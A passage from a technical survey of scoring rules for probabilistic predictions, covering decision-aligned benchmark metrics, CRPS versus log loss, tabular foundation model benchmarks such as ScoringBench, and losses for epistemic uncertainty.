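For numerical predictions, the user can either accept the model's best guess and incur its squared error, or abstain at a fixed cost. The user should accept when the predicted variance is no higher than the cost of abstaining. Squared error ignores the predicted variance, so it is not aligned with this task. Log loss for Gaussian predictions is aligned only if all variances and abstention costs stay above some minimum. It then weights each abstention cost in proportion to one over its square, which gives more weight to users with low abstention costs.

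### Prior-weighted utility metrics

To build a prior-weighted utility metric, a benchmark designer chooses a family of decisions and a set of weights, then uses the weighted average cost as the score. Schneider and colleagues call the weights a prior because they express a belief about which decisions users will face. The metric is decision-aligned by construction. The idea has a precedent in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), which weighted binary decisions according to the applications a designer had in mind.

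For yes-or-no decisions, Schneider and colleagues weight the values of c by a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 10, which peaks at c = 0.1. At the median, c = 0.148, a miss is 5.8 times as costly as a false alarm. The middle 90% of the weight covers cost ratios from 1.7 to 29. For top-k selection, their weights peak at selecting 1% of the cases.

The yes-or-no metric is strictly proper because it gives some weight to every range of thresholds. The top-k metric for classification is proper but not strictly proper, because halving every probability would leave the selection and the score unchanged.

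These weights suit many medical decisions but are unsuitable for very rare disasters. The weights fall to zero as c approaches zero, so the metric gives only about half as much weight as the Brier score to decisions where a miss is more than 100 times as costly as a false alarm. In the earlier rare-event example, with a true probability of 0.001, a forecast of 0.0001 scored slightly better than one of 0.002 under the Brier score. The gap is much larger under the proposed metric, where the excess loss for 0.002 is about five times that for 0.0001.

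The top-k metric for numerical predictions has the more basic problem that it is not proper, although Schneider and colleagues state that all their metrics are. It rewards high outcomes among the selected cases and subtracts a penalty for risk, but it calculates the penalty from the model's own predicted variance. If a model predicts the same variance for every case, lowering that variance improves the score without changing which cases are selected, so the metric rewards overconfidence.

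### The benchmark experiments

Schneider and colleagues tested the metrics with ten models for binary classification and ten for regression, on five data sets each. The models included logistic or linear regression, random forests, deep ensembles and several newer neural networks for tabular data. They split each data set into five parts, tested on each part in turn and averaged the results, then repeated this with 100 random seeds. For each metric, they compared the ranking of the models with the ranking by decision cost, using five sets of costs drawn at random from the proposed weights.

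The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree, although the paper gives the figure as 80%. The table shows the median tau for yes-or-no decisions.

| Data set | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | Prior-weighted metric |
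|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The prior-weighted metric did best on every data set, but it had an advantage because Schneider and colleagues drew the decision costs from the weights used to build it and calculated both the metric and the costs on the same test cases. If they had averaged over all the costs instead of drawing five, the metric's tau would have been 1 by definition. Even with this advantage, the metric ordered about 85% of model pairs correctly, against about 80% for log loss. ECE did worse than both proper scores on every data set, as expected from the theory, though its agreement with the costs was still positive.

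The top-k results for classification were mixed. On the mushroom data, the metric built for this task had a tau of 1.00, while log loss had −0.24. On the heart disease, ionosphere and sonar data, the 90% range for the metric's tau included zero. Schneider and colleagues suggest that selecting 1% of the cases may be too easy on many of these data sets, because every model then picks only positive cases.

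The evidence is stronger for numerical predictions with the option to abstain. Median tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.92 for the metric designed for this task and from −0.48 to 0.81 for log loss, with negative values for log loss on two of the five data sets. A benchmark that uses only log loss could therefore pick poor models for users who can abstain, at least under costs like these.

Schneider and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights matters by moving the peak of the actual costs from c = 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the metric. Agreement fell slightly at 0.5 and 0.9, but the metric stayed among the best. This suggests that the exact weights matter less on these data sets than the criticism of the Brier score implies.

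### Three case studies

The case studies are a fairer test because their payoffs do not come from the proposed weights. In the first, the operator of a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if production differs from the bid. Schneider and colleagues trained ten models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated the profit each would have earned in December. They resampled the 31 days 100 times to see how much the rankings varied.

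| Metric | Median tau with profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| First prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Schneider and colleagues describe the agreement for their metrics as stable and positive, but both ranges include zero. With ten models, a tau of 0.16 means a metric orders about 26 of the 45 pairs correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. The prior-weighted metrics had the highest medians and narrower ranges than the others, so they may be better than log loss here. An interval for the difference between two metrics would test this more directly, because the same resampled days affect both. One month at one wind farm is too little data to show that any of these metrics reliably identifies profitable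 models.

The second case study concerns credit approval. Approving a loan that defaults costs 75% of the credit line, and refusing a good customer costs the lost profit, so each customer has a different threshold. Averaged over two data sets, the prior-weighted metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed most closely with the financial results, even though the thresholds in one data set differed greatly from the assumed weights. In the third case study, a lender with a budget of 15,000 funds the loans most likely to be repaid, and the top-k metric came second.

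### Expected cost against calibration error

Ferrer and Ramos (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) argue that benchmarks should compare classifiers by expected proper scores and never by calibration measures. Many papers report ECE together with accuracy, but if one system has the better ECE and another has the better accuracy, readers can't tell from those two numbers which to use. They can choose by expected score, because it is the average cost of the decisions that people would make with the probabilities.

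They also argue that, contrary to a common claim, a system doesn't have to be well calibrated to be safe to use, because a less calibrated method can lead to better decisions, as method B did earlier.

To make scores easier to interpret, Ferrer and Ramos divide them by the score of a forecaster who always reports the class frequencies. If 10% of patients are sick, always reporting 0.1 gives a log loss of 0.325, so a model with a log loss of 0.39 has a normalised score of 1.2. A value above 1 means the model's probabilities are worse than those of a forecaster who ignores the patient's data. The developer should then recalibrate the model or discard it.

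Ferrer and Ramos reserve calibration measures for this kind of diagnosis. Their preferred measure, calibration loss, is how much recalibration improves the expected score. The improvement can be very large. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) report in *ECUASn* that recalibration lowered one speech system's normalised log loss from 1.97 to 0.008.

Ferrer and Ramos argue convincingly against choosing systems by ECE, but they go too far in saying that a lower expected score means better probabilities regardless of calibration. That claim holds on average over the score's weights but can fail for a particular user, as in the example of methods A and C. When the user's costs are known, the expected cost computed from them is the better measure, and their framework includes it as a special case.

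### Answers that a user can reject

Many systems give users only an answer and a confidence value. Estienne and colleagues propose ECUAS, a family of scores for such systems. Each score averages over possible costs of rejecting an answer. Accepting a correct answer costs nothing, accepting a wrong one costs 1, and rejecting an answer costs γ. The user should accept an answer when one minus its confidence is at most γ. The weight on each rejection cost is proportional to γ^(n−1), where the benchmark's designer chooses n.

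With n = 1, all rejection costs have equal weight. If the number of possible answers is very large, a correct answer scores u² and a wrong one scores u² + 2(1 − u), which equals 1 + (1 − u)². Since 1 − u is the confidence, the average score is the correctness Brier score plus the error rate.

Correctness scoring can give the same score to methods with different accuracy, and adding the error rate fixes this. Two methods in an earlier example both had a correctness Brier score of 0.13, although one was 80% accurate and the other 60%. Their ECUAS scores with n = 1 are 0.33 and 0.53, so the more accurate method ranks first. Unlike the area under the risk-coverage curve, ECUAS also penalises confidence values that rank answers correctly but are too high or too low.

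With n = 0, the score is u for a correct answer and u − log u for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Estienne and colleagues recommend this version when accepting a wrong answer could have severe consequences. As n grows, the score approaches the error rate.

The choice of n can change which system scores better. On CIFAR-10, VGG19, an overconfident network, made fewer errors than the smaller ResNet20. VGG19 had the better normalised score with n = 1 (0.127 against 0.141) but the worse one with n = 0 (0.312 against 0.237). Users of ECUAS therefore still have to choose weights. Estienne and colleagues also note that ECUAS may not suit users who set their rejection threshold from data and do not need to interpret confidence as a probability.

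### Decision curve analysis

Medical researchers often plot the result at each threshold instead of averaging over thresholds. Vickers and Elkin introduced this approach, decision curve analysis, in 2006. At threshold c, they calculate a model's net benefit as

(true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × c/(1 − c),

where n is the number of patients. The factor c/(1 − c) is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative.

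Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model predicts a risk above 0.1 for 250 patients, 80 of whom are sick. The net benefit at a threshold of 0.1 is 0.08 − 0.17/9, or 0.061. This is as good as treating 61 sick patients per 1,000 and no healthy ones. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and so does treating everybody at this threshold, because the 900 unnecessary treatments cancel the benefit of the 100 necessary ones.

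Net benefit is a rescaled version of the decision cost. It equals the share of patients who are sick minus (average cost)/(1 − c), so at any one threshold the two rank models in the same order. A decision curve shows the net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors might reasonably use. If one model's curve is higher throughout that range, that model is the better choice whichever of those thresholds a doctor uses. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the threshold.

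A single score is more convenient for ranking many models, and researchers can adapt one to the costs of errors in medicine. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) replaces the Brier score's constant weight with an asymmetric one that reflects clinical priorities. Flores and colleagues instead fix the ratio of the error costs and average over how common the disease might be, because hospitals with different patients may use the same model.

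### Who should choose the weights

Schneider and colleagues consider equal weighting pathological because it uses no knowledge of the decision. This criticism is fair when something is known about the decision. For example, a benchmark for cancer screening should not give half its weight to cases where a false alarm is worse than a missed cancer. But when nobody knows how people will use a model, expressing no preference between the two kinds of error is reasonable.

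Asymmetric weights also require someone to decide which class counts as the event. In the sonar data, the two classes are mines and rocks. Weights that penalize missed events heavily make sense if the event is a mine, but reversing the labels would put that penalty on missed rocks. The Brier score and log loss give the same result whichever class is the event. In Schneider and colleagues' own multiclass experiments, the Brier score did about as well as the prior-weighted metric, which supports using it as a default.

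For a specific use, the people who will bear the consequences should have the most say in the weights. A hospital can ask doctors and patients how many unnecessary treatments they would accept to avoid one missed disease. Model developers are poorly placed to choose because they could pick weights that favour their own method. Schneider and colleagues warn of this and recommend stating the weights openly, using at least two families of decisions, and also reporting the usual metrics.

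A general benchmark has no single group of users to ask about their costs. Its organisers can use log loss or the Brier score as the main measure and also publish each method's average cost at a range of thresholds. Readers who know their own costs can then find the best method for their purpose, even if it did not rank first.

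## Scores for numerical predictions

When the outcome is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the predictive distribution is usually continuous and gives every exact value a probability of zero. Log loss therefore uses the probability density at the outcome instead of a probability. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids densities by using the probability that the outcome falls below each possible value.

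### Gaussian log loss

Many regression models report a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assume that the outcome follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The log loss for an outcome y is then

log σ + ½ log(2π) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term rewards narrow forecasts, and the last term penalises misses, measured in units of σ.

A density can be greater than 1, so log loss can be negative and zero is no longer the best possible score. If σ is 0.1 and the outcome equals the mean, the density is 3.99 and the log loss is −1.38. The expected loss of a perfect Gaussian forecast is log σ + 1.419, which is negative whenever σ is below about 0.24.

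The log loss also depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies σ by 100 and adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the loss for every prediction. The differences between methods stay the same, but log losses from two papers are comparable only if both used the same units.

If the outcome equals the mean exactly, the loss falls without limit as σ approaches zero. When outcomes repeat, this can lower a model's average loss over a whole test set. If a fifth of the wines in a test set have a quality grade of exactly 6, a model can put 1% of its probability into a narrow spike at 6, which raises the loss by only 0.01 on each of the other wines. Once the spike is narrow enough, each further tenfold narrowing lowers the mean log loss by another 0.46, without limit. This is possible because log loss is strictly proper only for outcomes that have a density, which these grades lack.

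A narrow forecast that misses can produce a very large log loss. Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, trained two models on artificial data with a gap covering 30% of the input range, then tested them on the whole range. The log loss was 36.4 for an ensemble and 31.2 for an energy-based model, which learns the shape of the density directly. The true distribution scored −1.6. On three other data sets without a gap, every log loss was between −0.9 and 0.9. The large values correctly reflect overconfidence in the gap, but they give almost no information about how the two models compare elsewhere.

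### CRPS

Any threshold x turns a numerical forecast into a yes-or-no forecast of whether the outcome will be at most x. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution, the forecast probability is F(x). CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these forecasts over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. The true distribution gives the best expected Brier score at every threshold, so it also gives the best expected CRPS.

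For a point forecast m, F jumps from 0 to 1 at m. The squared difference is 1 between m and y and 0 everywhere else, so CRPS equals the absolute error, |y − m|. This lets a benchmark compare point forecasts and full distributions on one scale. When the outcome is uncertain, forecasting its true distribution gives a lower, and therefore better, expected score than any point forecast. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best point forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.798, and the true distribution has 0.564.

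Another formula for CRPS is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. It works for models that produce only samples, such as weather simulations. For a Gaussian forecast with z = (y − μ)/σ, it becomes

σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. The documentation for Lightning UQ Box prints this formula with a minus sign in front, which has to go if lower scores are to be better.

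Suppose two models both predict a mean temperature of 20°C, one with a standard deviation of 0.1°C and the other with 1°C. The table compares them for actual temperatures of 20°C and 21°C.

| Predicted standard deviation | Outcome | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20°C | −1.38 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 20°C | 0.92 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 21°C | 48.62 | 0.944 |
| 1 | 21°C | 1.42 | 0.602 |

At 21°C, the confident model's log loss is 47.2 higher than the other model's, but its CRPS is only 0.34 higher. The confident model would need 21 exact hits to make up for this miss under log loss, but only two under CRPS. For large misses, log loss grows with (error/σ)², while CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error.

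### Scores for part of the distribution

The interval score evaluates only a prediction interval. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. Such an interval from 15°C to 25°C scores 10 if the temperature is inside it and 30 if the temperature is 26°C.

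Raising the upper end of the interval by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount when the outcome is above the interval. The two effects balance when 5% of outcomes are above the upper end. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval runs from the true 5% quantile to the true 95% quantile. The score uses only these two quantiles of a forecast, so forecasts that share them get the same score even if they differ elsewhere.

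The weighted versions of CRPS, which Landsgesell and colleagues credit to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), emphasise a chosen region. Threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each threshold by a weight w(x). For example, a flood agency could give river levels above five metres a weight of 1 and lower levels a weight of 0. The only part of the forecast that would then affect the score is the predicted chance of exceeding each level above five metres.

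Quantile-weighted CRPS instead emphasises a chosen part of each forecast, such as its upper tail, whatever values that part covers. It uses the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, this loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the outcome is above the predicted quantile and 0.1 per unit when it is below. CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels α, and the weighted version multiplies the loss at each level by w(α). A weight of α² emphasises the upper tail, (1 − α)² the lower tail and α(1 − α) the centre. With α², the loss at the 90% quantile gets 81 times the weight of the loss at the 10% quantile. The flood agency would probably prefer threshold weighting, because the upper tail of a forecast for a dry week is irrelevant to floods.

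The energy score changes how much large errors count. It raises both distances in the sampling formula for CRPS to a power β between 0 and 2, so β = 1 gives CRPS. At β = 2 it becomes the squared error of the predicted mean and is no longer strictly proper. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate the effect with two point forecasts of a sine curve. The first is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, and the second is wrong by 2 on a fifteenth of the range and exact elsewhere. The second forecast scores better only when β is below about 0.9.

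### The case for log loss and the case for CRPS

CRPS has the same units as the outcome, so cases with more uncertainty have more influence on the average. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows that this can produce unintuitive rankings. If the predicted mean or standard deviation is off by a small, fixed fraction of the true standard deviation, the excess CRPS is proportional to that standard deviation, while the excess log loss is the same at every scale.

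Suppose two outcomes have true standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Model P predicts standard deviations of 0.2 and 1, while Model Q predicts 0.1 and 1.5.

| Model | Excess log loss | Excess CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.318 | 0.009 |
| Q | 0.128 | 0.028 |

Log loss gives Q the better score because its relative error is smaller, while CRPS gives P the better score because its error is on the more predictable outcome. When a test of weather maps predicts each station's reading from the others, isolated stations have the most uncertain forecasts, so they dominate the average CRPS.

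That weighting is sometimes right, as in Bolin and Wallin's example of disease cases in counties of different sizes, where treating relative errors equally would make each person in a small county count for more. The same reasoning applies to an electricity company that pays for every megawatt of error.

CRPS also has practical advantages. It can score samples and point forecasts, which have no density, and a narrow spike at a common value cannot lower it without limit. Bolin and Wallin propose a compromise, the scaled CRPS, which as a loss is

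E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

This score is proper, needs no density and treats relative errors alike at every scale. It penalizes the miss at 21°C much less than log loss does, giving the confident model 7.8 and the other model 1.1. It still falls without limit as a forecast narrows around the exact outcome, so it does not solve the problem of repeated values. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) applies the same idea to forecasts of extremes.

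Log loss is the better choice when models produce actual probability densities and relative errors matter. CRPS is better when outcome values repeat or when how much an error matters depends on its size in the outcome's units.

### How benchmarks convert the forecasts

Recent benchmarks of numerical predictions focus on tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. These models take the training rows of a new table as input and predict without updating their parameters. TabPFN outputs a histogram and TabICL outputs quantiles, so a benchmark must convert these outputs before comparing the models' densities.

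In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) used a grid of 200 equally spaced points. For TabPFN, they divided the probability in each bin by its width, interpolated between the bin centres and rescaled the result. For TabICL, they interpolated between the quantiles to get a cumulative distribution and took its slope. If house prices range from zero to €2 million, the grid points are about €10,000 apart, and that spacing is too coarse to represent a forecast accurate to €1,000.

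The effect on log loss can be large. In the temperature example, suppose a benchmark converts the forecasts to bins one degree wide, with one bin centred on 20°C. The confident model's log loss rises from −1.38 to 0 for the exact hit and falls from 48.6 to 15.1 for the miss. The other model's losses change by at most 0.04. Coarse bins therefore remove the reward and much of the penalty for very narrow forecasts. Quantiles also don't specify how probability is distributed beyond the outermost ones, so the log loss of an extreme outcome may depend more on the conversion than on the model.

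Izbicki and Rodrigues compared three foundation models with other methods on 39 data sets, using log loss, CRPS and the CDE loss. The CDE loss, ∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y) for a predicted density f and observed value y, is the Brier score's counterpart for densities. A foundation model had the best score on a large majority of the data sets under all three scores, so the main conclusion does not depend on which one is used. The foundation models' advantage shrank with more data, from the best CDE loss on 36 of 39 data sets with 1,000 training rows to 12 of 16 with 20,000.

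### ScoringBench

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares 51 models on 101 data sets. It divides each data set into five parts and tests on each in turn, using at most 2,400 rows for training and 600 for testing. The October 2026 revision reports results from 8 September 2026.

The benchmark stores every forecast as a histogram with probability spread evenly inside each bin. For density-based scores, it interpolates the cumulative distribution and cuts it into bins of equal width, which smooths out spikes at repeated values. Landsgesell and colleagues describe this step for models that do not produce histograms. If TabPFN keeps its own bins, which adapt to the data, a difference in density scores may partly reflect the bins. CRPS and the energy scores use the original, unsmoothed forecasts, so they are safer for comparing models with different kinds of output. The paper's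 list of scores omits ordinary log loss, but one of its density-based scores is very close to it.

Averaging raw CRPS over data sets would give the most weight to those whose target values have the largest scale, so the benchmark uses two other ranking procedures. One, Autorank, ranks the models from 1 to 51 on each data set and averages the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the models differ, and a Nemenyi test then gives the smallest difference between two mean ranks that counts as significant. With 51 models and 101 data sets, that difference is about 8.4.

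The other procedure keeps the size of the differences between models. On each data set, it subtracts the average score of all models from each model's score and divides by the standard deviation across models. It then averages each model's results over the data sets. One very bad model can inflate the standard deviation and make the others look closer together. In practice, the two procedures mostly agree, with an average correlation of about 0.97.

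The table shows each model's place, with its mean rank in brackets. RMSE, the root mean squared error, judges only the predicted mean.

| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 1 (8.7) | 1 (8.6) | 1 (8.6) |
| TabPFN v3 | 2 (8.7) | 2 (10.3) | 2 (9.9) |
| TabICLv2 | 12 (14.1) | 5 (12.6) | 13 (15.9) |
| RealTabPFN v2.5 | 24 (18.2) | 24 (17.8) | 25 (19.3) |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 28 (22.9) | 28 (22.8) | 22 (18.1) |
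| TabICLv2 with CREPES | 31 (32.0) | 32 (33.7) | 30 (23.2) |
| CatBoost with quantiles | 35 (36.6) | 40 (40.9) | 33 (33.7) |

The same four models lead in the same order on all three of these measures, although Landsgesell and colleagues emphasise that rankings depend on the score. Further down, the order varies by measure. TabPFN v2.6 is ahead of RealTabPFN v2.5 on RMSE but behind it on the other two measures, though none of these gaps reaches 8.4.

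The results for CREPES are stronger evidence that the choice of score matters. CREPES is a conformal method, which uses errors on held-out data to build intervals that contain the outcome at a chosen rate. Adding it to TabICLv2 made the mean rank significantly worse on CRPS and the interval score, but the difference on RMSE was within the margin, so a benchmark that reported only RMSE could have missed most of the decline.

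EXAONE Tabular's CRPS rank does not differ significantly from those of the next 21 models under the Nemenyi test. Seventeen of these are versions of RealTabPFN v2.5 that the researchers trained further. Such near-copies distort the ranks, because a slight difference in score can move a model from ahead of the whole group to behind it, a drop of about 20 places. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that the small training sets may also favour pretrained models.

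### Fine-tuning on one score

In a separate study, Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned copies of RealTabPFN v2.5, training each copy further with a different score as the loss. Many of the copies did not do best on the score they were trained on. The table gives mean ranks from the September results. CRLS, the continuous ranked logarithmic score, is like CRPS but adds up log losses over the thresholds instead of Brier scores.

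| Fine-tuned on | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 18.2 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
| CRLS | 11.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| CRPS | 12.7 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| 90% interval score | 19.7 | 15.5 | 20.2 |
| Squared error | 14.8 | 15.9 | 14.1 |

The copy trained on CRLS had a better CRPS than the copy trained on CRPS and a better RMSE than the copy trained on squared error. Training on the interval score improved the rank on that score but worsened it on the other two, perhaps because this loss depends on only two points of each distribution. Of the copies trained on energy scores, the one with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β tested.

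Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the loss interacts with the length of training, the model's capacity and other settings, but their experiments do not separate these causes. The improvements are also small. Training on squared error reduced RMSE by about 1% on average, and even the CRLS copy leads the original model by less than the 8.4 places that the Nemenyi test requires. That test is strict because it allows for every pair among 51 models, so a direct comparison of the two on the same 101 data sets might still find a reliable difference. Developers who care about one score should therefore try several training losses and use that score on held-out data to choose between them.

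## Epistemic uncertainty and what ordinary scores miss

A model can give an event a probability of 0.5 because it has learned that the event is as random as a coin toss, or because it has no information about the event. Log loss and the Brier score are the same in both cases, because they depend only on the reported probability and the outcome.

### Two ensembles with the same average

Suppose two ensembles, each with ten networks, predict whether a coin will land heads. In the unanimous ensemble, every network gives heads a probability of 0.5. In the divided ensemble, five networks give heads a probability of 0 and the other five give it 1. Benchmarks average the networks' probabilities before scoring them, so both ensembles forecast 0.5. Both get a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25 on every toss, whichever side comes up, so a larger test set would not separate them.

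Only the divided ensemble indicates a lack of knowledge. Each of its networks predicts that the coin always lands on one particular side, but the networks differ on which, so one toss would settle the question. The difference between the ensembles matters to someone who can learn from the result, though not to someone betting on a single toss.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a similar pair of coins. One is fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Suppose a player chooses a coin before each of ten tosses and earns a point for every head. Tossing only the fair coin earns 5 points on average. A better plan is to toss the unknown coin first, keep it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. This earns 10 points half the time and 4.5 on average the other half, or 7.25 overall. Someone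 who knows only that each coin has a 50% chance of heads has no reason to choose this plan.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Test sets don't include a correct value for a model's epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that no such value exists, because epistemic uncertainty depends on the learner's assumptions as well as the data. For example, a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways, so there should be more uncertainty about which fit is right.

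Benchmarks test epistemic uncertainty through proxy tasks, such as detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers train a model on one image data set, then measure its uncertainty on new images from that data set and on images from a second one. The AUROC is the probability that a random image from the second data set gets a higher uncertainty value than a random new image from the first.

A high AUROC shows that the uncertainty values can separate those two data sets, but not that the values are the right size.

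A model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well. A classifier trained on photographs of animals may also recognise drawings of them, and high uncertainty about those drawings would then be a mistake. A program that only recognises digits could pass an out-of-distribution detection test by separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, without using any information about what the classifier has learned. The test also misses gaps in what the classifier has learned about familiar data, such as a rare class with few training examples.

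### Losses for a distribution over distributions

The evidential methods EDL and PostNet train a network to report its epistemic uncertainty directly as a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the true probabilities. An ensemble roughly approximates such a distribution, with each network's forecast as one possible value.

One way to score a second-order distribution is to average the losses of the forecasts in it. The unanimous ensemble's average Brier score is 0.25. The divided ensemble's is 0.5, because half of its networks are exactly right and half are completely wrong. This loss separates the two ensembles, but it favours the unanimous one however little the learner knows. Because the Brier score and log loss are convex, a learner can always lower the loss by putting all its probability on its average forecast. After two heads in three tosses,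 for example, the best report is complete certainty that the probability of heads is 2/3.

EDL and PostNet counter this by adding a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, multiplied by a weight λ. Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for such a loss. First, the reported uncertainty should, on average, never grow with more data and should fall at some point. Second, the report should converge on the true probability with unlimited data. They prove that a λ that is too small violates the first requirement and one that is too large violates the second. Their proofs leave open a possible range of values in between, which they argue tighter bounds could narrow.

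The coin example shows why both problems arise. If the loss includes the penalty for every toss, the best report under the Brier score has a density proportional to

exp(−(average Brier score)/λ),

where the average is over the observed tosses. The number of tosses affects the report only through the share of heads. With λ = 0.01, a single head produces a report concentrated near 1, with a mean of about 0.94. Yet after a million tosses of a fair coin, the report still has a standard deviation of about 0.07.

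Bengs and colleagues also simulated a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best report on a scale from 0 to about 9.97. After ten tosses, the mean entropy was 0 with no penalty, 7.38 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10, so the reported uncertainty depended mainly on a setting the researchers chose. With λ = 1, the mean entropy still fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. These values match a penalty counted once for the whole data set, as in ordinary Bayesian inference, but the paper's formula counts it once per toss.

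### Why one outcome is not enough

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any other loss could work. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the second-order distribution R when the outcome is y. For a learner with belief Q, the expected loss is the average over probabilities drawn from Q and outcomes drawn from those probabilities. The loss is strictly proper if, for every Q, reporting Q has a lower expected loss than any other report.

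The two ensembles show that this is impossible. A learner with either belief expects heads half the time, so for any report R, both expect a loss of

½ L(R, heads) + ½ L(R, tails).

The same reports are therefore best for both learners. This means the loss cannot be strictly proper, because the unanimous report would then have to be the only best one for the first learner, and the divided report the only best one for the second. The argument works for any two beliefs with the same average forecast, including forecasts of numbers. The only assumption is that the loss compares the report with one outcome at a time.

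Bengs and colleagues' own proof makes further assumptions. For classification, it covers two kinds of loss:

- The loss changes almost continuously with the report, and it is lower exactly when the report gives the observed class a higher average probability.
- The loss is sometimes lower for a report that gives the observed class a lower average probability, and it satisfies a condition that roughly means the classes have similar costs.

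With two classes, the second set of conditions means that one report has a lower loss than another whichever class occurs. A learner whose honest report is the one with the higher loss can then reduce its loss by giving the other report.

For the first kind, the theorem's claim that no such loss is proper is too strong. With two classes, the ordinary Brier score of the average forecast meets the conditions and is proper, because no report scores better than an honest one. It is not strictly proper, because every report with the same average as the honest one scores equally well. In the published version, Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not completely rule out a suitable loss. The argument from equal averages does rule out a strictly proper one.

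They attribute the problem to the data, which contain only outcomes, whereas scoring a distribution over probabilities would require observing the probabilities. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which then influences the model's uncertainty estimates.

### Joint log loss

The impossibility result does not apply to losses that score several outcomes together. Suppose the same coin is tossed twice. The unanimous ensemble gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 0.25. The divided ensemble gives two heads a probability of 0.5, two tails 0.5, and the mixed sequences zero.

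We calculate these joint probabilities by multiplying each network's probabilities for the two tosses and then averaging over the networks. Averaging first would give both ensembles the same joint probability, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Joint log loss is minus the logarithm of the joint probability assigned to the observed outcomes. The unanimous ensemble has a loss of 1.386 whether or not the two tosses match. The divided ensemble has a loss of 0.693 if they match and an infinite loss if they differ. Disagreement between networks therefore lowers the loss only when the outcomes depend on a shared unknown.

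The losses are finite for a less extreme ensemble, in which half the networks give heads a probability of 0.1 and half give it 0.9. The table shows the expected joint log loss for two tosses.

| Coin | All networks say 0.5 | Half say 0.1, half say 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1.386 | 1.650 |
| Chance of heads is 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 1.386 | 1.165 |

The joint probability of two heads equals the square of the average forecast plus the variance of the networks' forecasts, so scoring pairs of tosses tests both the average and the variance, but not the whole second-order distribution. Suppose half the networks in one ensemble forecast 0.25 and half forecast 0.75, while in another ensemble an eighth forecast 0, an eighth forecast 1 and the rest forecast 0.5. The two ensembles have the same average and variance, and their joint probabilities are identical for two or three tosses and first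 differ at four.

### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues built a benchmark around this idea. A randomly generated neural network, hidden from the methods being tested, sets the true probability that each point on a plane belongs to one of two classes. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points, then predicts the labels of new points, one at a time or ten together. The tests cover three levels of label noise.

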